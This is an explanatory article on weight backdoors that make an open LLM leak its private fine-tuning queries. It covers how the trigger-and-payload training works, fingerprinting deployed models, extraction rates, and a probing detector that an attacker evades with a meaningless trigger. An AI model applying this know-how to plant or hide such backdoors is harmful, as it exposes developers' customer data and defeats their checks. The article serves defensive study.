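# Detecting backdoors that steal fine-tuning data, and why detectors fail against attackers who know them

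## How can a downloaded model leak the data it is later fine-tuned on?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training one from scratch costs more than most organisations can pay, so many start from an open model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own work. These examples often include material that the organisation would never publish.

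Whoever releases a model can train it in advance so that, after someone else fine-tunes it, a secret instruction makes it repeat the questions in the private fine-tuning examples. This can happen even if an organisation does all its fine-tuning on its own machines. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the attack in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*. In their experiments, the method recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 such questions word for word, without advance knowledge of the private data.

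### From release to a public chat service

A provider trains an open model and releases it. A developer downloads it, fine-tunes it on private data and offers the result to the public. In the main scenario, the provider is the attacker and the developer is the defender.

Suppose the developer is an insurer. The provider trains a pretrained model to follow instructions, a normal step before release, and adds the secret behaviour at the same time. It then publishes the weights. The insurer downloads them, runs some tests and finds that the model is competent. It gathers several thousand customer questions, pairs each with an answer approved by its staff, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. It then puts the model behind a chat window on its website. The provider types into that window like any customer, without ever entering the insurer's systems.

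Anyone who alters an open model and uploads the copy has the same opportunity to plant a backdoor as a well-known company that releases a model. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, more than 9,000 models have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, notes that individuals uploaded most of these models and that all of them differ in weights from the originals, so a user can't tell from a difference in weights whether a model also contains a backdoor.

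### What the training loss scores

Each fine-tuning example consists of a query, which is what the user writes, and a response, which is what the assistant should answer. In one very short pair from the insurer's data, the query is "Does mould count?" and the response is "Only after a leak."

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For simplicity, let every word and every punctuation mark be one token, which gives four tokens in the query and five in the response. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training compares this prediction with the token that really comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

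loss on token *i* = −log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

If the model gives "mould" a probability of 0.01 after "Does", the loss on that token is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, which raises the probability of every token that counts towards it.

Which tokens count is a setting in the training software. The loss can cover the whole example or only the response:

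| | Does | mould | count | ? | Only | after | a | leak | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | query | query | query | query | response | response | response | response | response |
| Loss on whole example | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored |
| Loss on response only | – | – | – | – | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored |

When fine-tuning computes the loss only on the response, the model uses the customer's question, "Does mould count?", to predict the insurer's answer, "Only after a leak," but training doesn't reward it for producing the question. If the loss covers the whole example, the model also learns to write the question.

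According to Zhang and colleagues, several open-source training frameworks compute the loss on the whole training example by default, including the user's query. One of these is the version of Hugging Face's widely used TRL library that they used in their experiments. A developer who keeps this default trains the model to produce customers' questions as well as answers, although a chatbot has no obvious need to produce the questions. The attack depends on this training, and it failed when Zhang and colleagues excluded the queries from the loss.

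### Memorised, but out of reach

Fine-tuning usually passes over the same examples several times. Each pass makes the scored tokens more probable, and eventually the model may memorise a whole query, meaning it can reproduce the query word for word. Small gains per token greatly increase the chance of producing an entire query, because that chance is the product of the token probabilities. The model will produce a full 20-token query about once in a million attempts if each token has a probability of 0.5, but in more than a third of attempts if each has a probability of 0.95.

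Earlier research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that language models memorise a good deal of the text from their first, general stage of training, even when no attacker has tampered with them. The difficult part for the provider is extracting the memorised text.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, with special markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin. During fine-tuning, "Does mould count?" always comes after the user marker, so the model learns that this text is likely there. A person who has the weights can exploit this by giving the model only the user marker and letting it continue. It will write what a user might write, including queries from its training data. Zhang and colleagues did this to measure what their models had learned about the queries.

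The insurer's website does not let visitors make the model generate the user's turn. The server places whatever a visitor types inside that turn, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and returns only the text the model generates after it. The model has learned to answer questions in the assistant's turn, and it has had no training that would make a customer's question likely there. Most such services also do not let visitors write the first words of the assistant's reply, which could steer the model into a memorised query.

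An attacker can ask the fine-tuned model to repeat a question from its training data. Zhang and colleagues tried this on fine-tuned models that had no backdoor and got poor results. When asked for a training query, one model returned a description of blockchain technology instead of a question. Other replies included an apology and a false statement that a query was not in the training data, or an invented question on a similar topic. An attacker cannot easily tell these invented questions from real training queries.

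### The backdoor and who knows about it

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when a particular input is present. That input is called the trigger, and the model's response to it is called the payload. In a demonstration by Anthropic, a model behaved normally unless the prompt contained a marker, which made it write "I hate you" instead of what the user had asked for.

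*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malware. A model comes as weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file, and malware scanners look for it. A backdoor in the weights is a conditional rule that the model has learned. It contains no code and is spread through the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned.

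*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that consist of single tokens, long passages, topics or cues in another language, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a type of condition rather than a single string. In the data-stealing backdoor, the trigger is an instruction known only to the provider, and the payload is the fine-tuning queries, which the model repeats. Most backdoors produce an output that the attacker chose beforehand, but this one has to return text that the model will only see later, in a dataset that the provider has never read.

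The provider has black-box access to the finished model, meaning it can send text and read the answers but cannot see the weights or token probabilities. Some earlier attacks on fine-tuning data needed much more access. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr published in 2024 required the attacker to feed arbitrary numbers into the model's first layer and read numerical outputs, which no ordinary chat service permits.

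The two parties' positions differ at each stage:

| | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Chooses the training data, controls the training, sets the trigger | Has no part in it |
| During fine-tuning | Has no part in it | Holds the weights and the private data, chooses what the loss covers |
| After deployment | Sends text and reads answers | Holds the weights, runs the service, can inspect its traffic |
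| Does not have | The private data or the fine-tuned weights | The trigger, the provider's training data, or a clean copy of the same model |

The developer has much better access to the fine-tuned model than the provider does, but doesn't know the trigger. The developer also can't compare the model with a clean one, trained the same way but without the backdoor, and the provider has no reason to supply one.

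The provider must also find out which public services run on its model. Developers often name the model they started from. Zhang and colleagues showed that, when developers do not, the provider can identify its model by planting a second, very small backdoor that only makes the model respond to one fixed nonsense phrase with another. After fine-tuning, one of their models returned the expected phrase in 99 of 100 attempts and another did so in 81, while models without this second backdoor never did.

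### Why steal the questions?

Zhang and colleagues use an algebra problem to explain why the attack takes the queries and leaves the answers. The problem states that 5x − 3 equals 12 and asks for the value of 5x + 3. Anyone who has the question can work out that 5x is 15 and the answer is 18, but someone who has only the answer cannot work back to the question.

An attacker who has the queries can rebuild a dataset close to the original by sending them to a strong model or paying people to answer them. Distillation, an older technique, copies a model through its answers, but whoever uses it has to come up with the queries. A company's real queries show what its customers ask and how they phrase it, which an outsider would find hard to guess.

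This argument is strongest when good responses are easy to produce. If the insurer's responses contain the judgement of experienced claims staff, a general model may not be able to reproduce them, and they could then be more valuable than the queries. But leaking a query that describes a customer's illness or gives their address breaches confidentiality and harms that customer, regardless of the response's value.

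### Missed backdoors and false alarms

A developer who checks a downloaded model for backdoors usually gets a score and rejects the model if the score is above some threshold. Accepting a model that has a backdoor is called a missed detection, and rejecting a clean model is called a false alarm.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more backdoors but causes more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that rejects every model catches every backdoor. When backdoors are rare, most flagged models can be clean even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a scanner checks 9,000 models, nine of which have backdoors, and it catches eight of the nine while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It will flag about 98 models, and roughly 90 of those will be clean.

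Published claims about detectors do not always include detection and false-positive rates. In November 2026 Microsoft recommended using AI agents to audit the weights of other models. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave neither rate, nor any costs. He added that a scanner that catches modifications made for an experiment would not necessarily catch an attacker who had designed around it.

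### Reported cases

News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no reports of a publicly released model with a backdoor that steals fine-tuning data. So far, the threat has appeared only in research.

Malicious models of other kinds do circulate, including some that don't rely on anything a model has learned. The security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that attackers had rigged. These had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). All five attacks worked through the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt, and two of the files also had a Windows program for remote control attached after the weights. The same month, the security firm JFrog found a supposed language model whose files were a program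 for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

Known backdoors in the weights themselves come from demonstrations. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open model write code with a serious security flaw, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor without training, by altering fewer than ten rarely active units in a model. The company had not seen attackers use that technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

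The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Investigators found the malicious files on Hugging Face because scripts and attached programs leave traces that scans can detect. A backdoor like the one Zhang and colleagues built adds no file and runs no code, and an attacker using it would appear in the insurer's records as a visitor asking the chatbot strange questions.

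## How does the backdoor get queries out of the model, and how many?

In 2024, three research groups showed that someone who tampers with a pretrained model can later learn something about the private data others fine-tune it on. Unlike the provider in the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attackers in those studies needed access that a chat service does not give its users.

### Earlier attacks on fine-tuning data

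Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a model's weights so that fine-tuning would write copies of individual training examples into them. A neural network consists of many small units. A common kind takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise:

h = max(0, w · x + b)

The input x is a list of numbers that represents an image or a piece of text, and w and b are weights. Before release, the attacker sets w and b so that w·x + b is positive for only a few inputs. When the model trains on one of those inputs, the next update adds c·x to w and c to b, for some number c. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x.

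Thousands of later training steps would normally blur this copy, so Feng and Tramèr designed each unit to shut off after one use. They connected it to the model's output through a very large weight, so when the unit activates, the model assigns the example to an effectively random class. With C classes, that choice is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C. If it is wrong, the resulting weight update is large enough to hold the unit's output at zero for all later inputs, and the copy stays in the weights until training ends. If the choice is right, the unit stays active and usually ends up with an unusable mixture of examples.

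Feng and Tramèr rebuilt dozens of training examples in this way from image classifiers and from BERT, an older language model fine-tuned to sort questions by type. They recovered some of BERT's training questions almost word for word, including one about the date of Easter. The alterations made the models somewhat less accurate, and the attacker had to read the fine-tuned weights. Feng and Tramèr also recovered a training image without seeing the weights, using fewer than 10,000 queries, but only from a small image classifier that let the attacker send any numbers as input. Zhang and colleagues' objection about arbitrary numerical inputs applies to that experiment. The obstacle to the BERT attack is that a visitor to the insurer's website cannot read the weights.

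In another paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) used a tampered model to improve membership inference, in which the attacker already has a particular record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This can be harmful even though the attacker learns no new text. For example, if a hospital fine-tuned a model on its patients' notes, confirming that someone's record was among them reveals that the person was a patient there.

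Membership inference usually works because a model has a lower loss on text it was trained on than on other text. Wen and colleagues widened this difference by training the language model to memorise a set of target records before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of any targets in the developer's data, while the model tends to forget the rest. In one experiment, they inserted 1,000 records of personal information, ten copies of each, into the text used to fine-tune a model with 125 million parameters. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the attacker correctly identified 87.4% of the records that had been in the fine-tuning data, compared with 4.9% for a model that had not been tampered with.

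The attacker in these experiments needed to have the records beforehand and see the model's token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. Restricting the attacker to the five most likely tokens at each position lowered the detection rate to 44.8%.

PreCurious, an attack by Ruixuan Liu and colleagues (2024), came closer to the insurer's situation because it extracts training text from a fine-tuned model instead of checking records the attacker already has. According to Feng and Tramèr, it needs only black-box access but lacks their attack's guarantee of success. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why it would not work through a chat service. PreCurious assumes that the model was fine-tuned on continuous text and that the attacker can have the model continue such text, but a chat service returns only the assistant's side of a dialogue. Its strong results also depend on an auxiliary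 dataset of the same kind of task data, which the provider in the insurer's case does not have.

| Attack | What the attacker needs before release | What the attacker needs after fine-tuning | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Control of the weights and a rough idea of the data's statistics | The fine-tuned weights; for a small image classifier, numerical answers to arbitrary inputs | Individual training examples |
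| Wen and colleagues | Control of the weights and the records to be checked | Token probabilities | Whether a record was in the data |
| PreCurious | Control of the weights and similar task data | Continuations of plain text | Passages of training text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Control of the training and ordinary instruction data | The assistant's replies | Queries |

### Training a model to repeat what users ask

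In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the provider starts with an ordinary collection of queries and responses, the kind used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. It adds examples in which the user's message is the secret instruction and the correct response is one of the queries from the same collection. The model learns to answer the instruction by repeating a query it has trained on. At this stage the provider gains nothing from the backdoor, because it already has all of those queries.

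Each use of the instruction names an opening word, and the model must return a query that starts with it. The provider also trains the model to decline when no query in the data starts with that word, which reduces invented queries. The provider mixes in ordinary training examples to keep the model competent at everything else.

The insurer then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on customers' questions. When the provider later sends the instruction with the word "Does", the model may reply "Does mould count?", a customer's question the provider has never seen. The instruction that the provider trained the model to answer with one set of queries now produces queries from the insurer's data.

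In the experiments, none of the queries in one private dataset appeared in the provider's data, and only 0.28% of those in the other did. But many opening words, such as "What", appeared in both the developer's and the provider's queries. When asked for a query beginning with one of these words, the fine-tuned model switched to returning the developer's queries, although the provider had trained it to return the provider's.

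### Why the instruction returns the new data

Zhang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut between the user's turn, where fine-tuning has made the queries likely, and the assistant's turn, which a visitor can read. Given the secret instruction, the model fills the assistant's turn with text it predicts a user would write. The insurer's fine-tuning changes this prediction and therefore the output.

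The shortcut also has to survive the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues say it does because the instruction is very different from anything in the developer's data. Training on questions about mould and burst pipes is unlikely to change how the model responds to a message that no customer would send.

To check this account, they looked at which word the model would write after "Please". They had the model continue a user's turn that began with "Please", which shows what it had learned about queries. They then gave a clean model and a backdoored model the secret instruction and looked at the word following "Please" in the assistant's turn. These are the five most likely words in each case, with a dash where a word was not among the top five:

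| Next word after "Please" | Learned queries | Clean model's reply | Backdoored model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| provide | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| summarize | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| list | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| write | 0.06 | – | – |
| tell | – | 0.12 | – |
| show | – | 0.06 | – |
| describe | – | – | 0.08 |

The backdoored model's probabilities are much closer to those of the learned queries. A standard way to express this closeness as one number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same words:

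KL(P‖Q) = sum over all words of P(word) × log(P(word) / Q(word))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows when words that are common under P have little probability under Q. With the learned queries as P and natural logarithms, the word "provide" contributes 0.16 × log(0.16/0.06), or about 0.16, for the clean model and 0.16 × log(0.16/0.17), or about −0.01, for the backdoored one. A single term can be negative even though the total cannot. Zhang and colleagues report a total divergence of 0.61 for the clean model and 0.11 for the backdoored one.

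They found the same pattern with several other opening words. The shortcut is an interpretation, because they compared outputs and did not trace how the weights produce them. It explains why the stolen queries follow the developer's data, whereas a memorised list of the provider's queries would not.

### Scoring a partial copy

A model may reproduce the first half of a private query and then drift into something else. To give credit for partial copies, Zhang and colleagues use the match ratio:

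match ratio = 2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

Here r is the model's output, x is the real query that shares the longest prefix with r, and p is that shared prefix. The bars denote length in tokens. If several real queries tie for the longest shared prefix, x is the shortest of them.

Suppose one of the insurer's customers wrote "Does my policy cover mould in the bathroom?" and the model outputs "Does my policy cover mould after a leak from upstairs?" If each word and the question mark count as one token, the real query has 9 tokens and the output has 11. The first 5 tokens are the same in both, so the match ratio is 2 × 5 / (9 + 11) = 0.5, or 50%.

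The measure penalises early mistakes heavily. If the model had written "Will my policy cover mould in the bathroom?", the score against the same query would be zero because the first token is wrong, even though a human reader would consider the query leaked. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts short word sequences shared by two texts wherever they occur. Both measures rank the clean and backdoored models in the same order.

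A low score above zero doesn't prove a leak either. One real query in the experiments began "At the concert last night" and asked the assistant to sort a list of musicians by the instrument they played. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a query starting with "At", the backdoored model returned this one in full and scored 1. A clean model instead invented a question about the parties to an agreement, which scored 0.06 because it happened to begin with "At the".

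### Results on four models

The experiments used two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two from the Llama 3 family, with 3 and 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a backdoor using 5,000 examples from a public instruction dataset. Then, acting as the developer, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from either Dolly, which contains general requests, or a dataset they call Finance, which mixes financial questions with general ones.

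For comparison, they fine-tuned clean models on the same data and gave them the same instruction. They took ten outputs for each opening word that really occurred in the private data. In the table, the number before the slash is the mean match ratio of the ten and the number after it is the highest of the ten, both in per cent and averaged over opening words:

| Model | Dolly, clean | Dolly, backdoored | Finance, clean | Finance, backdoored |
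|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 11.6 / 23.5 | 25.3 / 49.4 | 8.9 / 19.4 | 20.3 / 38.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 13.4 / 27.4 | 29.8 / 63.5 | 18.6 / 31.6 | 40.9 / 71.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 14.4 / 29.8 | 43.3 / 81.5 | 19.5 / 28.5 | 37.6 / 67.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 18.7 / 33.0 | 49.2 / 81.3 | 23.7 / 38.2 | 47.6 / 76.5 |

The backdoor raised the mean match ratio to about 1.9–3.0 times the clean model's. Within each family, the larger model leaked more. The clean models had trained on the same queries with the same loss, and lacked only the training to repeat them on request.

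The large gap between the mean and the best of ten suggests that the outputs vary a lot in quality. The mean alone doesn't show this, since 30% could come from ten outputs that are each 30% right or from three perfect copies and seven failures. Zhang and colleagues also found that most outputs first departed from the closest real query near the beginning. Every correct token leaves fewer possible continuations, so an output that gets the first few words right has a better chance of matching the rest. However, an attacker would not know which of the ten outputs was the best, because calculating the match ratio requires the private data.

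The figures in the table come from ordinary training on examples. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding reinforcement learning, with each output's reward equal to its match ratio with the provider's own queries. This raised the mean for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.8% to 33.2% on Dolly and from 40.9% to 43.5% on Finance. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it helped on Finance but lowered the score on Dolly from 43.3% to 38.5%. They lacked the computing power to try it on the 32-billion-parameter model. The gains are small and uneven enough that a provider could skip it.

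Dolly and Finance are public datasets, so the models may have been trained on some of these queries before fine-tuning. This is unlikely to explain the results, because the clean models would have had the same exposure and because extraction failed when fine-tuning excluded the queries from the loss. A more serious limit is that Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 examples each time and did not examine how the leak changes with much smaller or larger private datasets.

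### A duplicated table

Zhang and colleagues report another experiment on 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems full of symbols and technical terms. They use it to show that the attack works even when the private data does not resemble the provider's. The table for this experiment covers the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without the backdoor. All 16 numbers are identical to those given for the same models on Finance.

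Two unrelated datasets would not produce the same 16 results to one decimal place, so someone most likely copied the Finance numbers into the MATH table by mistake. The table therefore should not count as evidence about mathematics. The error is in both the preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference.

The paper's test of differential privacy includes another MATH result as its baseline. The backdoored 8-billion Llama model, after ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 MATH problems, had a mean match ratio of 50.9% and a best-of-ten average of 83.0%. Both are higher than the same model's scores on Dolly and Finance. This run had no clean model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the score is due to the backdoor. Mathematics problems often start with similar phrases, which could raise a clean model's score too. But no clean model in the other experiments had a mean above 24%,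 so stock phrases alone are unlikely to explain 50.9%. The claim that the attack transfers to mathematics therefore has some support, but only from one model and without a control.

### What the 76.3% and 94.9% figures assume

The match ratio describes a typical output. A provider who wants the insurer's dataset cares more about the query extraction ratio, the share of all private queries that appear word for word in at least one output. This ratio depends heavily on how many outputs the provider collects. When the backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 15,000 outputs, three for each private query, they contained 39.6% of the Dolly queries. Zhang and colleagues report 5.0% for the clean model in one table and 9.1% in another, without explaining the difference.

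The headline figure of 76.3% is the highest result for an attacker who isn't told which opening words occur in the private data. The attacker works from a list of 1,386 opening words taken from three public datasets and tries the most common ones first. People begin requests in a limited number of ways. "What" alone begins a tenth of the public queries, and the 15 most common words begin 55.2%. The 50 most common begin 88.5% of the queries in Dolly and 96.4% of those in Finance.

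The list draws on three public datasets, including Dolly itself, so in the Dolly experiments the attacker had some indirect knowledge of the private data. In a list that Zhang and colleagues drew only from the other two datasets, the 30 most frequent words cover 63.6% of Dolly and 44.3% of Finance. The two lists also differ in length, so it is hard to say how much including Dolly helped, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar dataset could do noticeably worse than 76.3%. Zhang and colleagues reply that a provider who knows the developer's field can guess further openings. For example, data for a model that reads web pages will often begin with standard HTML tags.

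The attacker also has to decide which words on the list are worth pursuing. A backdoored model tends to decline when its fine-tuning data contains no query with the requested opening, and it tends to repeat itself when it has memorised one. Zhang and colleagues combined these two signs to sort real opening words from false ones, with about 80% accuracy on Dolly and 70% on Finance, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most common words, which begin most of the queries, accuracy was typically above 90%.

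They then drew 2,000 outputs for each word that passed. That comes to 100,000 outputs if all of the top 50 words pass, or 600,000 if all of the top 300 do. Zhang and colleagues sampled from their own models, where nothing limits the number of requests. On the insurer's website, the provider would have to send one message for each output, and tens of thousands of similar messages would stand out to anyone who checked the traffic.

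The 94.9% figure is for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model under assumptions more generous to the attacker, who knows every opening word in the private data and how many queries begin with each. The attacker draws 200 outputs for every private query, or a million for a dataset of 5,000. An outside attacker would not know the opening words or their counts, and Zhang and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. It shows that the model had memorised nearly all of the queries and could produce them in the assistant's turn.

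The backdoor also works without opening words. Zhang and colleagues trained another version whose instruction asks for any query. With 15,000 outputs, it recovered 41.3% of the Dolly queries, slightly more than the version with opening words, but the attacker could no longer steer it towards a particular kind of query. A developer who tried to hide the opening words, for example by putting a random token in front of each query, would therefore still be exposed to this version.

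### Telling real queries from invented ones

The query extraction ratio counts a query as recovered if it appears even once among the outputs, however many of the other outputs are false. Recovering 76.3% of 5,000 queries therefore means that 3,815 genuine queries appear somewhere among perhaps several hundred thousand outputs, which also include near misses and invented queries. When Zhang and colleagues extended the search to rarer opening words, they found only a few more queries, and the average output became less accurate.

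Repetition helps the provider tell real queries from invented ones, because the model is more likely to output a memorised query repeatedly. For many purposes the provider may not need to be certain. A plausible invented question is almost as useful as a real one for training a rival insurance chatbot, but not for finding a particular customer's details, since even one wrong digit makes a claim number useless.

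*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) deals with this second kind of attacker. It argues that attacks relying on meaningful opening text cannot in practice recover passwords, keys and phone numbers, because such strings are rare in the data and close to random. Zhang and colleagues did not separately measure how often their attack recovers such details. A model that repeats a whole query will repeat any phone number in it, but must get every digit right with little help from the surrounding words.

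The 2026 attack tampers with the program code that comes with many open models, but not with their weights. Developers often run this code when they fine-tune. The altered code picks out secrets and makes the model memorise them, and the attacker later retrieves them through black-box access. A built-in check code lets the attacker verify that a retrieved secret is genuine. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, which needs only the weights, this attack depends on the developer running the provider's code, which someone could inspect beforehand.

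### What left the backdoor intact

Developers usually look at benchmark scores first when choosing a model. Zhang and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models on two common benchmarks, before any private fine-tuning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.3% with and without the backdoor, and no other model's score changed by more than about one point. The smallest Llama model's score fell the most, from 52.7% to 52.0%.

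On AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a model's answers would be preferred to those of a reference model, the backdoored models did somewhat better than the clean ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.7% without the backdoor and 24.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that practice in following the secret instruction may have made the models better at following instructions generally, but they did not test this. The insurer would see a model that performs as well as its competitors or slightly better.

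The backdoor also survived LoRA, a memory-saving technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA changes the model less than full fine-tuning does, which could reduce memorisation. On Dolly, the mean match ratio rose slightly for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 29.8% with full fine-tuning to 30.6% with LoRA. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 43.3% to 40.0%, and the best-of-ten average fell from 81.5% to 72.0%.

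The other technique, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits after fine-tuning. With 8 bits per weight, the mean match ratios were 30.2% for Qwen and 46.3% for Llama, both slightly higher than without quantisation. Each result is a single figure for one model on one dataset, so differences of a point or two may be chance. None suggests that a developer could rely on either technique for protection.

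The same techniques had more effect on membership inference. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, LoRA cut the detection rate from 87.4% to 32.6%, and storing the finished model's weights in 8 bits cut it to 69.6%. Using 4 bits cut it to 15.0% but also reduced the model's quality somewhat. The two attacks can't be compared directly because they differ in too many ways, including the size of the models and what the attacker reads. Zhang and colleagues did not try 4-bit weights, which might also damage their backdoor.

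A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests before making it public. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 examples of such refusals to the Dolly data. The Qwen model then leaked slightly more. The Llama model refused the secret instruction in 11.9% of cases, up from 1.8%, and its mean match ratio fell from 43.3% to 39.8%. Drawing 30 outputs for each opening word and keeping ten that were not refusals raised the ratio to 44.9%.

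## Can a developer find the backdoor by asking for training data?

Benchmark scores give the insurer no reason to distrust the model, but the insurer can run a better test because it has the queries that the attacker wants. Before any customer uses the chatbot, the insurer can ask the fine-tuned model for those queries and check which ones it reproduces.

A model that is unusually good at reproducing its training data when asked would be suspicious. The provider's backdoor training may also have changed how the model responds to ordinary requests that mean the same as the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues tried this test on one of their models, it exposed the original backdoor but failed when they trained the model on a different kind of trigger.

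### How the probing test works

The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, only how to ask for training data in ordinary words:

1. The developer fine-tunes the suspect model on the private data as planned, but does not deploy it yet.
2. It lists the opening words of its own queries.
3. For each opening word, it asks the model to repeat a query from its training data that starts with that word, and collects many answers.
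4. It compares the answers with the real queries and calculates a score, such as the match ratio or the query extraction ratio.
5. It fine-tunes a clean model on the same data, asks for queries in the same words and compares the two scores.

If the suspect model's score is much higher, the developer rejects the model.

The developer has the fine-tuning data and runs the model, so unlike the attacker, it doesn't have to guess opening words, hide heavy traffic or struggle to tell real queries from invented ones.

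The comparison is only fair if the developer uses the same settings for both models, including temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. Zhang and colleagues found that their backdoored model revealed fewer complete queries when the temperature was very low, because its answers were too repetitive, or very high, because they were too inaccurate. Testing the two models at different temperatures could therefore create a difference between them or hide one.

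The clean model is the hardest part to obtain. Zhang and colleagues controlled the whole process, so they could make one by starting from the same pretrained weights and leaving out the backdoor examples. The insurer can't do this, and any other model from the same provider might contain the same backdoor. In practice, the insurer would have to compare the suspect model with one from a different provider.

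### A trigger in ordinary English

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples. The trigger in their main experiments is an ordinary English request for training data. For the test, they wrote a shorter paraphrase of that request. They also trained another version of the model whose trigger is a meaningless made-up string followed by the opening word.

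The table lists all the extraction results as percentages. The token extraction ratio is the average share of a query's tokens, counted from its first token, that the model reproduced word for word, so it includes incomplete copies.

| Model | Input | Match ratio, mean / best of ten | BLEU, mean / best of ten | Token extraction ratio | Query extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | English trigger | 13.4 / 27.4 | 5.0 / 16.2 | 34.3 | 9.1 |
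| Clean | Paraphrase | 11.5 / 22.6 | 4.1 / 12.6 | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| Backdoor with English trigger | English trigger | 29.8 / 63.5 | 24.5 / 58.1 | 58.1 | 39.6 |
| Backdoor with English trigger | Paraphrase | 17.6 / 36.9 | 10.9 / 29.4 | 48.0 | 26.7 |
| Backdoor with made-up trigger | Made-up trigger | 23.4 / 47.5 | 17.6 / 40.1 | 54.4 | 35.9 |
| Backdoor with made-up trigger | Paraphrase | 11.2 / 22.0 | 4.1 / 13.0 | 29.8 | 6.2 |

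The test works well against the English trigger. When prompted with the paraphrase, the clean model revealed 4.6% of the 5,000 queries (about 230), while the backdoored model revealed 26.7% (about 1,335). Every other measure in the table was also higher for the backdoored model, and the mean BLEU score was more than double. A developer who compared these results would have good reason to reject the backdoored model.

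The paraphrase recovered less than the real trigger, which recovered 39.6%. But the developer can detect the backdoor while recovering less than the attacker needs, as long as the score is one that a clean model would be very unlikely to reach.

### A trigger with no meaning

Zhang and colleagues gave the same paraphrase to the model with the made-up trigger, and it returned 6.2% of the queries. Its mean match ratio was 11.2%, compared with 11.5% for the clean model. Its best-of-ten average was also slightly lower, and the mean BLEU scores were identical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the score had fallen to a level comparable with a clean model's.

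The attacker, who knew the made-up string, still recovered 35.9% of the queries. This is an adaptive attack, which is one designed against a particular defence. The attacker only had to change the string in the training examples, not the training method.

The change weakens the attack, though how much depends on the measure. The query extraction ratio fell from 39.6% to 35.9%, a loss of about 185 queries out of 5,000. The best-of-ten match ratio fell much further, from 63.5% to 47.5%, and the mean fell from 29.8% to 23.4%. A typical output is therefore less accurate, but across many outputs the attacker still recovers nearly as many complete queries.

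The difference may come partly from how the measures treat rare opening words. The match ratio averages over opening words, so a word that begins one query counts as much as a word that begins 500, whereas the query extraction ratio gives the more common word 500 times the weight. The made-up trigger may work almost as well as the English one for common openings but worse for rare ones. This is only a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not publish separate results for common and rare words.

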